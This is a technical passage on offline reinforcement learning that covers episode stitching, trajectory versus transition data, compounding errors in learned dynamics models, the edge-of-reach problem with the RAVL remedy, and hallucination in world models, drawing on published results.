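None of these experiments deliberately cut episodes short. Short episodes make extrapolation more common because each cut leaves a final state that has no recorded action in that episode. This affects one transition in 91 with 91-step episodes and one in 16 with 16-step episodes. When states are continuous, another recording is unlikely to pass through exactly the same state, so the algorithm has to rely on similar states.

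### Stitching episodes together

Relying on similar states also makes short episodes useful, because it allows stitching, which means combining pieces of different episodes into a course of action that no single episode contains. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives a minimal example. In some episodes, the agent starts in state A, goes to state B half the time, and then always makes the wrong move and earns nothing. In others, it starts elsewhere, reaches B, makes the right move and earns 1. The best plan from A is to go to B and make the right move, although no episode includes both.

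Q-learning finds this plan in two updates. The second group of episodes gives the right move at B a value of 1. Going from A to B then gets a value of γ × 1, because the update uses the value of the best action at B, whatever action came next in the episodes from A. Bootstrapping stitches episodes together automatically if they share a state.

Return-conditioned supervised learning does not use bootstrapping. It trains a network to predict the action from the current state and the episode's total return, then chooses actions by giving the network a high return as input. This avoids runaway values, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that it finds the best policy in a deterministic environment if some fraction of the episodes from every starting state achieves the best return. In the example, no episode from A earned 1, so the data don't show which action from A would lead to a return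 of 1. Conditioning on a return of 0 leads to B only half the time. Unlimited data of the same kind would not change this.

A neural network's output might still happen to be correct, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested two such methods on a point moving around a wall to a goal. In the easier dataset, some episodes led from the start to a place that other episodes connected to the goal. RvS, which uses only the current state, did almost as well as the bootstrapping methods. Decision Transformer, which uses the whole history, failed completely because no recorded episode that began at the start had reached the goal. The harder dataset added episodes that went the wrong way from the start, and RvS failed as well. Its earlier success had come from copying the most common action rather than from stitching episodes together. One of the two bootstrapping methods, TD3+BC, also struggled on the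 harder dataset, possibly because it includes a term that keeps its actions close to the recorded ones, including those in the misleading episodes.

A method that needs complete, successful episodes requires a very large number of them when tasks are long. In another example from the same paper, the environment is deterministic and has only four states, but the number of episodes required still grows as 10 to the power of half the task's length, reaching about 10 billion for 20 steps. A bootstrapping method needs only enough examples of each transition.

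### Sixteen-step episodes in a ninety-step task

This suggests that bootstrapping should be enough to cope with short episodes. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. Their environment is a 64-by-64-pixel image of two rooms joined by a single door. A dot moves up to 2.45 pixels per step and has 200 steps to reach a goal in the other room. In the batch, each episode starts at a random location, and the dot mostly keeps to one general direction. The episodes contain no rewards, so each method must learn to reach places in general and receives a particular goal only at test time.

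The standard batch had about 3 million transitions in episodes of 91 steps. Sobal and colleagues also made batches with episodes of 64, 32 and 16 steps, adjusting the number of episodes to keep the total close to 3 million transitions. The hardest trips take around 90 steps, so no 16-step episode contains one from beginning to end.

They compared six methods. Four of them learn a policy that receives a goal as input:

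- GCBC imitates the recorded actions that led to a given later state.
- CRL learns which later states tend to follow from a state and action.
- GCIQL learns the values of goals by bootstrapping.
- HIQL also bootstraps, but uses one policy to choose nearby subgoals and another to reach them.

The fifth method, HILP, learns a map of the environment in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them. It then trains a policy to move across the map in any requested direction. The sixth, PLDM, learns a dynamics model instead of a policy. At test time it searches for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will approach the goal, takes one step, and searches again.

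| Method | Success with 91-step episodes | Success when no episode passes through the door | With 16-step episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% | Failed |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% | Failed |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% | Failed |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% | Failed |
| HILP | 100% | 100% | Held up |
| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% | Held up |

GCBC's failure fits the earlier result on return-conditioned learning, since it replaces the return with a goal but still learns from what happened within single episodes. The failures of GCIQL and HIQL are more surprising because both methods bootstrap. Sobal and colleagues suggest that they fail because both methods take the training state and goal from the same episode. In 16 steps the dot can travel at most 39 pixels, and at its average speed no more than about 20, so the policy is never trained with a goal in the far corner. But taking goals from other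 episodes did not help, so this explanation may be incomplete. A method that can stitch in a small table evidently will not always do so in a large network.

The two successful methods need to learn less from each episode. HILP's policy only has to learn how to move in a direction, and 16 steps are enough to show that. PLDM only has to learn what each action does, and it connects the steps when it plans. Planning made it about 100 times slower than GCIQL, at 13.4 seconds per test episode against 0.12. PLDM was also the weakest method on the long episodes.

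The test with the door separates the effect of episode length from the effect of having episodes that connect the rooms. The episodes were as long as before, but each stayed in one room, whereas about 35% of the standard episodes went through the door. The four goal-conditioned methods again did badly, and PLDM lost more than half of its success rate. HILP still reached every goal. It must have generalised correctly from movements elsewhere, because the batch contained no transition through the door and would have been the same if an invisible barrier had blocked the doorway.

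The 16-step experiment was also an easier test of short episodes than many real recordings would be. The starting locations were random, so the short episodes still covered both rooms, and the total amount of data stayed the same. If all the episodes had started in one corner, they would have left most of the environment unseen, and even a good map and a good model could not have made up for that. The environment was deterministic and simple, and Sobal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to physical robots.

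Some researchers add the missing connections to the data instead of changing the learning method. *ASTRO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) selects pieces of episodes that are within reach of one another, according to a learned estimate of travel time. A generative model proposes actions to connect them, and a learned dynamics model predicts the states in between. Training on the resulting longer episodes raised average performance across several batch algorithms by 9.7 points, or 32.7%, on OGBench, a set of difficult benchmark tasks. However, the connecting segments are simulated rollouts, so if the dynamics model omits a wall, a segment could pass through it and teach the policy to walk into it.

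### Whole trajectories or separate transitions

A batch can also lose the order of its transitions, for instance when someone shuffles them before storing them. With few states this does not matter, because in a Markov decision process counting separate transitions gives the same estimated dynamics as counting along whole episodes. The theoretical question is whether losing the order matters when there are so many states that the data rarely contain the same one twice and the algorithm has to generalise.

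This theory relies on two assumptions, realizability and concentrability. Realizability means that the set of value functions the algorithm can choose from contains the correct one. Concentrability, a strong form of coverage, requires a constant C such that no policy, at any step, visits any state-action pair more than C times as often as it occurs in the data. For years, researchers did not know whether these assumptions were enough to learn a good policy from an amount of data that does not grow with the number of states.

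Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that good data coverage and candidate value functions that include the correct ones are not enough for sample-efficient learning, at least when the data are separate transitions. Their construction has two actions, a coverage coefficient C of at most 16, and only two candidate value functions, which between them include the correct values for every policy. Even so, the number of samples any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. With 10³⁰ states, that is on the order of 10 billion transitions.

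The difficulty comes from having data about too many states. The batch includes states that no policy can reach, and the algorithm cannot distinguish them from the states that matter. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline learning, calls the data about unreachable states "spurious data".

Real batches contain only reachable states, so Foster and colleagues prove a second result for data that actual policies could have produced. The number of samples must then grow with the number of states, or else exponentially with C or with the effective horizon. But Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, point out that this proof relies on data from only the first two steps of each episode. The proof would fail if the batch revealed anything about the third step or later, so it establishes the result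 only for extremely short recordings.

Complete episodes can remove the barrier. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, assume a task with a fixed number of steps H and a batch of full-length episodes from a single behaviour policy, which the algorithm need not know. They keep concentrability and assume that the Q-values of every policy are, to a close approximation, weighted sums of d known features. A near-optimal policy then requires a number of episodes on the order of

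C⁴ · H⁷ · d⁴ / ε²

where ε is the permitted loss of return, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The number of states does not appear.

The proof shows why the order of the steps matters. In some states the choice of action makes almost no difference, and these states break an otherwise simple linear structure. The algorithm skips them by treating a stretch of such states as one long step, adding up the rewards along the way and noting where the stretch ends. A complete episode contains the information needed to do this, but a set of separate transitions does not show which one followed which.

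The result shows what is possible in principle but is far from a practical method. With C = 10, H = 10, d = 5 and a permitted loss of 1 out of a maximum return of 10, the formula gives about 60 trillion episodes. Tkachuk and colleagues also leave open whether any algorithm can do the calculation in a reasonable time.

Jia and colleagues reach a negative answer for a different problem, estimating the value of one given policy while assuming only that the candidate functions include that policy's Q-values. In their examples, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the batch consists of complete episodes and C grows only polynomially. If every candidate function gives two states the same values, the algorithm can do no better than merge them, and coverage in the merged problem can be exponentially worse than in the original. They also show how to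 turn any hard case whose data are separate transitions from a real policy into an equally hard case with complete episodes.

| | Data | Candidate functions include | Task | Is a moderate amount of data enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Separate transitions | The values of every policy | Find a good policy | No |
| Tkachuk and colleagues | Complete episodes | The values of every policy, as weighted sums of known features | Find a good policy | Yes |
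| Jia and colleagues | Complete episodes | The values of one given policy | Evaluate that policy | No |

The two results on complete episodes are consistent with each other. Evaluating a policy is not obviously harder than finding a good one, so the results probably differ because of the candidate functions. Features that describe the values of every policy carry a lot of information about how the environment works, much more than a function that describes the value of a single policy.

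The positive result does not extend to short recordings, because its episodes run from the first step of the task to the last. If a recording stops partway through a stretch that the algorithm would skip, it shows neither the total reward of the stretch nor where it leads. It is therefore safer to store whole episodes, with the order of the steps and the reason each recording stopped. Researchers can split them into transitions later but cannot reliably reverse the split.

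## Simulated rollouts, growing errors and cut-off value estimates

A simulator can continue from where a recording stops. If a recording ends with the pole leaning 6 degrees, a dynamics model can predict the effect of a push from there, and then of the next one. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes a tradeoff in choosing how long these rollouts should be. The model's errors accumulate in long rollouts, while short ones rely more on bootstrapping, which accumulates errors in the value estimates. Designers have usually kept rollouts short, sometimes to a single step.

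### How a model's errors compound

A dynamics model predicts one step at a time. To simulate ten steps, the program feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one. From the second step on, the model starts from a slightly wrong state and adds a new error.

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a short proof of how large the total can become. Suppose the environment is deterministic, and the real and simulated trajectories start in the same state and receive the same actions. The model's error in a single step is at most ε, and the real dynamics stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor L per step. If e(k) is the distance between the simulated and real states after k steps, then

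e(k+1) ≤ ε + L · e(k)

The first term is the new error, and the second is the old error after the real dynamics have carried it forward. Since e(0) = 0, this gives

e(k) ≤ ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

As an illustration, treat the pole's angle as the whole state, and suppose the model mispredicts it by at most 0.01 degrees per step. The largest possible error is then:

| Growth factor L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
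|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07° | 0.10° | 0.10° |
| 1 | 0.10° | 0.50° | 1.00° |
| 1.1 | 0.16° | 11.6° | over 1,000° |

With L = 1.1, the bound on the error reaches 11.6 degrees after 50 steps, almost the 12-degree lean at which the episode ends. A bound this large is useless, because the simulated pole might be upright when the real one has fallen. An L above 1 is realistic for an unsteady pole, because a pole leaning 3 degrees falls faster than one leaning 2 degrees, so the gap between them widens. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), L is also usually above 1 in chaotic systems and when robots handle objects.

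Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) tested this in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, using small artificial systems whose stability they could set exactly. In stable systems, the prediction error soon levelled off, as in the first row of the table. In truly unstable ones, it grew so fast that they could not plot it. They also varied the noise, the amount of data and the type of model, and concluded that the system's own dynamics mattered most.

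The formula assumes that the one-step error stays below ε in every state the rollout reaches, even ones that the real environment would never produce. Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this assumption can fail in a simple video game. The player shoots at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model's only input is the current image, which doesn't show which way a bullseye in the centre is moving, but it can predict everything else perfectly. Although a player can score without hitting a bullseye, this flaw leads to larger errors in a rollout. The first misplaced bullseye creates an image unlike any in the training data. The model predicts the next image badly and the one after that worse, and within a few steps the targets themselves tend to disappear.

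That model had the lowest possible one-step error. Talvitie describes another that makes the same mistakes on real images but still gives sensible predictions when its input is already faulty, which makes it useful for planning. One way to get such a model is to train it on its own predicted states, with the correct real states as targets. This can backfire when the environment is random. If a real coin lands heads and the simulated one lands tails, the training would penalise the model for correctly predicting that a coin showing tails will still show tails.

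### Short rollouts from real states

A simpler remedy is to stop each rollout before the errors become large. The best-known algorithm that does this is model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). It works as follows:

1. Create a policy, a Q-function and a dynamics model, all untrained, and two empty stores, one for real transitions and one for simulated ones.
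2. Train the model on the real transitions. The model is an ensemble of neural networks, each of which outputs a mean and a variance for the next state and the reward.
3. Take one action in the real environment with the current policy, and add the transition to the real store.
4. Draw a large number of states at random from the real store.
5. From each of these states, run the current policy in the model for k steps and add the results to the simulated store. At each step, a randomly chosen network from the ensemble makes the prediction.
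6. Update the Q-function and the policy many times on the simulated transitions. MBPO leaves this to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns Q-values by bootstrapping and trains the policy to prefer actions with high ones.
7. Return to line 3, and every so often to line 2 to retrain the model.

Janner and colleagues call the rollouts in line 5 branched because they branch off from real trajectories. Several earlier methods started every rollout at the beginning of the task, so they could reach later stages only by simulating everything before them. With branching, a one-step rollout can start from any state that a real trajectory has visited, so rollout length no longer depends on task length.

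The batch version leaves out line 3. It uses the batch as the real store, trains the model on it once, and usually mixes some recorded transitions with the simulated ones in line 6.

Janner and colleagues also derived a bound that shows how the choice of k involves a trade-off. After combining terms, it becomes

real return ≥ branched return − 2 · Rmax · [γᵏ · ε_π/(1−γ)² + k · ε_m/(1−γ)]

Here ε_π measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the old policy, which collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error under the new policy. The first term in the brackets arises because the rollouts start from states that the old policy visited, and it shrinks as k grows. The second is the accumulated model error, which grows with k. An extra step improves the bound as long as γᵏ · ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if ε_m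 is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.1 or more.

These lengths are not a practical guide, because in the 11-step case the bound allows the real return to fall short by almost 2,000 · Rmax, although no return can exceed 100 · Rmax. An earlier version of the bound used only the model's error on the old policy's data and made worst-case assumptions about the new policy. Under that version, the best choice was always k = 0, which means not using the model. Janner and colleagues justified the less pessimistic version by measuring how a model's error grew as the policy moved away from the data. The error grew more slowly for models trained on more data.

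The case for short rollouts is therefore mainly experimental. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but a fixed length of 1 gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced worse policies, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance of SAC alone after 3 million. The policies also showed little sign of exploiting the simulator. Returns in the model closely tracked real returns on Hopper and tended to be lower than the real ones on the other tasks.

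All of these experiments included line 3, so real experience could correct an overestimated value for a state just beyond the end of the rollouts, but a batch method can't make this correction.

### States at the edge of reach

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this missing correction, rather than model error, causes most of the trouble on the standard batch benchmark. Their explanation depends on which states the rollouts can reach. Suppose that all rollouts start from states in the batch and last k steps. A state is edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at step k but no policy can reach it any earlier. (When transitions are random, almost any state may have a tiny chance of appearing early, so the definition then requires only that this chance be below a small threshold.)

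A corridor of cells numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on makes a convenient example. In each cell a policy can stay, move left or move right. Staying in cell 0 earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns anything. With γ = 0.99, staying in cell 0 forever is worth 100, and the best plan from any other cell is to walk back there. The batch contains only cells 0 and 1, the simulator is perfect, and rollouts last two steps. A rollout that starts in cell 1 and moves right twice produces two transitions:

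- from cell 1, move right, earn 0 and arrive in cell 2;
- from cell 2, move right, earn 0 and arrive in cell 3.

The first transition updates the value of cell 1 from that of cell 2, and the second updates cell 2 from cell 3. But no transition ever starts in cell 3, because every rollout that gets there ends there. Its value is part of a target but never receives an update, so it keeps whatever number it had at the beginning. If that number is 120, the learned values become:

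| Cell | Updated? | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 100 | 116.4 |
| 1 | Yes | 99 | 117.6 |
| 2 | Yes | 98 | 118.8 |
| 3 | Never | 97 | 120 |

The policy now moves right from cell 0, away from the only reward. Its choice in cell 3 is arbitrary, but whenever it steps back to cell 2 it moves right again, so its real return is 0. The simulator is accurate here, and more two-step rollouts would not fix the problem. Three-step rollouts would correct the choice in cell 3 but leave the same problem in cell 4.

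An initial value of 50 in cell 3 would have done no harm, because the policy would have avoided the cell. But a large environment has many edge-of-reach states, and taking the maximum tends to select the overrated ones. With a neural network, the values can also grow without limit, as the values of untried actions can when an algorithm learns directly from recordings.

Rollouts let the policy try any action in the states they pass through, which solves the problem of untried actions there. The problem returns at the last state, where the rollout ends before the policy can act.

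Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, had already warned that updating real states towards the values of simulated ones can mislead a policy. They were concerned with imperfect models, which can generate states that do not exist. An edge-of-reach state, by contrast, may be real, and the simulator may correctly predict the transitions leading to it.

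Sims and colleagues first tested their explanation on a point moving in a plane. Each action added a small displacement to the point's position, and every rollout started in a square around the origin. A full episode had 30 steps, but the rollouts stopped after 10. The simulator used the true dynamics, so the short rollouts were the only departure from ordinary reinforcement learning.

The policy improved for about 25 rounds of training. It then began to head for places with no data, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states. From then on the Q-values grew without limit and performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the rewards.

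Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced the Q-values of edge-of-reach states with the correct ones. The values stayed stable and the policy succeeded, although the correction affected only 0.4% of the states seen in training. This is strong evidence that errors at edge-of-reach states caused the original failure, because nothing else was changed. The correction is not a practical remedy, since it requires the correct Q-values, which training is meant to find.

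### Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics

The next test used D4RL, a standard collection of batches from simulated robots. Its scores run from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert. MOBILE, then a leading method, trains an ensemble of dynamics models and lowers its value targets where the models disagree. Sims and colleagues replaced MOBILE's learned models with the environment's true dynamics and kept the rollouts short. Scores should have risen if model error had been the main obstacle.

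Instead, MOBILE fell from 112.6 to 6.1 on the Hopper batch that mixes data from a partly trained policy and an expert ("medium-expert"). On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it fell from 87.7 to 7.2 with data from a partly trained policy alone ("medium"). The score for HalfCheetah, a running robot, barely changed on the medium batch, going from 74.6 to 72.2. (The last figure may contain a slip. The paper prints the same result for another HalfCheetah batch, and gives the fall as 7%, whereas these scores imply 3%.)

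When the model's errors disappeared in this test, so did MOBILE's penalty, because there was no longer any disagreement to penalise. Without the penalty, nothing held down the values at the end of the rollouts. The test therefore shows that the penalty had also been restraining these values, an effect its designers had not intended. It does not show that accurate models are harmful in themselves. Every method that penalises only model uncertainty loses its penalty under the true dynamics, so Sims and colleagues treat the MOBILE result as covering all of them.

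They also checked whether simulator exploitation could explain the runaway values with learned models. Without a penalty, Q-values on Walker2d medium-expert rose above 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, a policy would have to earn about 10⁸ per step to reach that value. The average reward per step was 3.96 both in the model and under the true dynamics, and on the Hopper and HalfCheetah batches they checked, the model's rewards were slightly too low. So inflated model rewards did not cause the runaway values. Similar rewards do not rule out errors in the predicted states as the cause, but the true-dynamics test does, because the collapse occurred there without any model errors.

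It is less clear why HalfCheetah avoided the problem, but rollout length may be part of the reason. When running their own method, Sims and colleagues used five-step rollouts on the three HalfCheetah batches in this test and one-step rollouts on all the Hopper and Walker2d batches. With one-step rollouts, every state that a rollout can reach outside the batch is edge-of-reach by definition.

### Taking the lowest of several estimates

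The remedy that Sims and colleagues propose is Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL). It keeps the short rollouts but trains several Q-functions, usually 10, from different random starting points. Each of them learns from the same target, which uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ · min over i of Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

Where the rollouts provide plenty of updates, the Q-functions give similar values, and taking the minimum changes little. Edge-of-reach states get no updates, so the values there can differ widely. Suppose that five Q-functions give cell 3 of the corridor values of 60, 85, 97, 110 and 120. The minimum is 60, so moving right from cell 2 is worth 0.99 × 60 = 59.4. Walking back to cell 0 is worth 98, so the policy turns back.

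The reduction grows with the disagreement among the estimates. For 10 independent, normally distributed estimates, the lowest is on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the reduction is about 1.5 if the standard deviation is 1 and 31 if it is 20. Taking the lowest estimate deliberately applies the optimizer's curse in reverse. The method can fail if all the Q-functions overestimate the value of the same state, so RAVL includes a training term that keeps them different from one another.

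On the nine batches in the true-dynamics test, the scores were as follows:

| Batch | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
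| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

With learned models, RAVL does about as well as MOBILE, even though it has no penalty for model uncertainty. With the true dynamics, RAVL improves slightly, while MOBILE loses more than half of its performance. RAVL's small gain suggests that errors in the learned models did little harm to its performance on these tasks. The comparison somewhat favors RAVL, because Sims and colleagues retuned the strength of its diversity term for the true dynamics. They could not retune MOBILE in the same way, because its penalty was zero at any strength.

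The wider claim, that earlier penalties worked mainly by suppressing edge-of-reach values, has weaker support. Model uncertainty should be higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. Sims and colleagues compared the penalty in MOPO, an older method, with the disagreement among RAVL's Q-functions, and found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three batches. Even the highest correlation means that one quantity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The penalties do fall partly on edge-of-reach states, but much of what they penalise lies elsewhere.

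### When the model is the problem

Sims and colleagues acknowledge that edge-of-reach effects dominate on these benchmarks because the learned models are highly accurate, and that elsewhere these effects could be mixed with model error. On a version of the benchmark in which the policy sees only images, RAVL worked better with the penalty for model uncertainty than without it, which suggests such a mix.

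Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, found much less accurate models in the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robot tasks. They used one-step rollouts, so errors could not compound. MBPO still did no better than a random policy on six of the 15 tasks, although SAC learned those six without a model. On the six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the older suite on which MBPO had done well, the model's error settled well below 25% of the size of the correct output. On the six failed tasks it stayed above 25%, and on the two hopping tasks it was above 100%.

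They also substituted a perfect simulator, much as Sims and colleagues did, but got a different result. MBPO then learned on tasks where it had failed completely, so model error had been a major obstacle. But on four of the six tasks in this comparison, it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC, so something else was also wrong. Because their version of MBPO continued to collect real data, the experiment is a poor test of the edge-of-reach explanation.

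In a follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), Barkley and Fridovich-Keil traced the failures to two ordinary design choices. The network learned to predict the next state and the reward together, and because their scales differed, the reward had too little influence on training. On a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, the predicted rewards clustered near zero even when the real ones were much higher. The network also predicted the change in state instead of the next state, which made its predictions on this task much more uncertain. After they corrected both choices, MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where it had failed.

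The reward failure made the value estimates too low rather than too high, so it was not strictly policy overfitting. It does show that a learned model can be badly wrong after one step, in which case shorter rollouts do not help. Two related algorithms that filter out or penalise uncertain simulated transitions failed in the same way until they had the same fix. RAVL would not have helped with the rewards either, because taking a minimum can only lower an estimate further.

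*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) also provides independent support for the edge-of-reach explanation. Using learned models, it found severe overestimation when rollouts were short and there was no penalty. Which problem dominates seems to depend on the task and the model. The value estimates are at fault if the Q-values far exceed any total the simulated rewards could reach, and the model is at fault if it makes large single-step errors on held-out real transitions.

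### Rollouts in which the policy can react

The bound at the start of this section compares trajectories that receive the same list of actions. So do the measurements by Lambert and colleagues and a well-known illustration in the MBPO paper, in which a 450-step hopping sequence gradually degrades when the model replays it. A policy, however, chooses each action based on the state that the previous action led to.

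Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024), in *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*, tested how much this matters on the cart-pole balancing task. They distinguish blind rollouts, where the actions are fixed in advance, from informed ones, where the policy chooses each action from the current simulated state. Their batch contained 20,000 transitions from random pushes, which kept the pole up for only 22 steps on average. They trained small neural networks on these transitions to predict the next state.

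In blind rollouts, even the best model drifted away from the true trajectory well before a few hundred steps. In informed rollouts, the simulated pole stayed close to the real one throughout, except with a model trained for only one pass over the data. Suppose the model puts the pole 1 degree too far to the right. A good policy pushes the cart to the right, which brings the simulated pole back upright. The same policy also keeps the real pole upright, so the two stay close. In the earlier table's terms, the cart by itself may have L = 1.1, while the cart and policy together may have L = 0.9.

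They then used informed rollouts of 1,000 steps to estimate the value of a policy, with γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1 per step. The typical error was 3.9 out of a possible 100. Fitted Q evaluation, which learns values from the recorded transitions by bootstrapping, had a typical error of 26.1. A network of the same size had an error of only 6.4 when it learned from the rollout estimates, so network size does not explain the larger error.

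Long rollouts also improved policy learning. Wissmann and colleagues replaced the bootstrapped values in neural fitted Q iteration, an established batch method, with values from long rollouts. The share of training rounds that produced a perfect policy, one that balanced the pole for at least 5,000 steps in every test episode, rose from 3.8% to 23.3%. More than three quarters of the rounds still produced an imperfect policy, and finding the good policies required tests in the real environment, which a batch method cannot access during training. The long rollouts also made each round considerably slower.

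These results show that long rollouts need not ruin value estimates on a smooth task with four state variables, but not that rollout errors are harmless in general. Feedback helps only if the policy is good enough to bring nearby states closer together, which a policy that lets the pole fall will not do. Feedback also cannot correct for a model that is wrong about what the actions do. For example, if the model leaves out wheel slip, a policy that reacts to every simulated lean can balance the simulated pole for 1,000 steps and still fail to balance the real one.

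### Where large world models go wrong

Recent world models generate video instead of a handful of numbers. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still lists compounding error among their main challenges, especially where scenes are visually complex or objects collide. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked more closely at where such models fail. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks and studied its hallucinations, by which they mean predictions that look plausible but depart from the true dynamics. They found three kinds:

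- **Perceptual.** The model misrepresents the scene before it predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, for example, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- **Action-marginalized.** The predicted future hardly depends on the action, so the model continues the video plausibly but is useless for comparing actions.
- **Scene-diverging.** Something impossible happens during a rollout, as when the ball in a game of Pong jumps back into play after a point.

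Shorter rollouts can reduce only the third kind of error. A policy trained in the wrong maze will learn the wrong route however short its rollouts are, and a policy cannot learn which actions are better from a model that ignores them.

Hansen and Wang argue that all three kinds come mainly from poor coverage. On the four tasks they mapped, errors were concentrated in places that the training data rarely covered. They devised three warning signals that need no knowledge of the true outcome, such as how much the prediction changes when the model regenerates it with different random noise. Across 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude with the actual quality of the rollout. Sampling every task equally often during training, instead of favouring tasks with more footage, slightly reduced all three signals and made rollouts more accurate.

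Hansen and Wang's test on ten new tasks shows that the kind of extra data matters as well as the amount. Without further training, planning with the model earned an average score of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for random actions. They then collected 50 real trajectories per task in different ways and retrained the model on each set. The score rose to 0.33 when they chose actions for which a warning signal was high, and to 0.36 with data from experts or human players. It fell to 0.23 with random actions and to 0.16 when the agent did nothing, even though both sets had made the model's pictures of the new tasks far more accurate. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be noise.

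## Restricting the set of policies

An algorithm that compares fewer policies tends to overestimate the value of the policy it chooses by less. It may also choose a better policy if the excluded policies are mainly ones whose values it would have misjudged.

### What a smaller class gains and gives up

Arumugam and colleagues prove a short bound that separates the benefit from the cost. Let V be a policy's real value and V̂ its value on the estimated dynamics. Let π be the policy with the highest real value of all, and ρ the one with the highest real value in the restricted class. The algorithm returns ρ̂, the policy in the class with the highest estimated value. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

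V(π) − V(ρ̂) = [V(π) − V(ρ)] + [V(ρ) − V̂(ρ)] + [V̂(ρ) − V̂(ρ̂)] + [V̂(ρ̂) − V(ρ̂)]

The third bracket cannot be positive, because no policy in the class has a higher estimate than ρ̂. The second and fourth are each the value error of one policy in the class, so neither exceeds the largest such error. Therefore

loss ≤ [V(π) − V(ρ)] + 2 · (largest value error in the class)

The first term is the loss from leaving the best policy out of the class. Enlarging the class can only reduce this term and can only increase the second. The proof does not depend on where V̂ comes from, so the result applies to an inaccurate simulator as well as to a small batch.

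In the example with gentle and firm pushes, the full class contains both policies, so it loses nothing by excluding a policy. But the firm policy's value error is 90.8, which makes the bound on the loss 181.6. The actual loss was 24.4. Keeping only the gentle policy reduces the bound to zero, whereas keeping only the firm policy makes the class just as small but still loses 24.4. Which policies a restriction removes therefore matters more than how many it removes. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally good policies, keeping a random 100 would reduce the average overestimate only from 16 to 13.

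### A shorter planning horizon

One of the simplest restrictions is to plan with a smaller discount factor than the one that defines the task. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain why this can help. Write γ_eval for the discount factor that measures the final result and γ for the one used in planning. Fix the rewards, let the transition dynamics be anything at all, and count the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of dynamics. Jiang and colleagues prove three things about this set:

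- With γ = 0 it contains a single policy, as long as no state has a tie for the highest immediate reward.
- Raising γ never removes a policy from the set.
- For γ close enough to 1, it contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. (This requires that the highest available reward differ between states.)

With 10 states and 2 actions, the number of candidates therefore grows from 1 to at least 256, out of 1,024.

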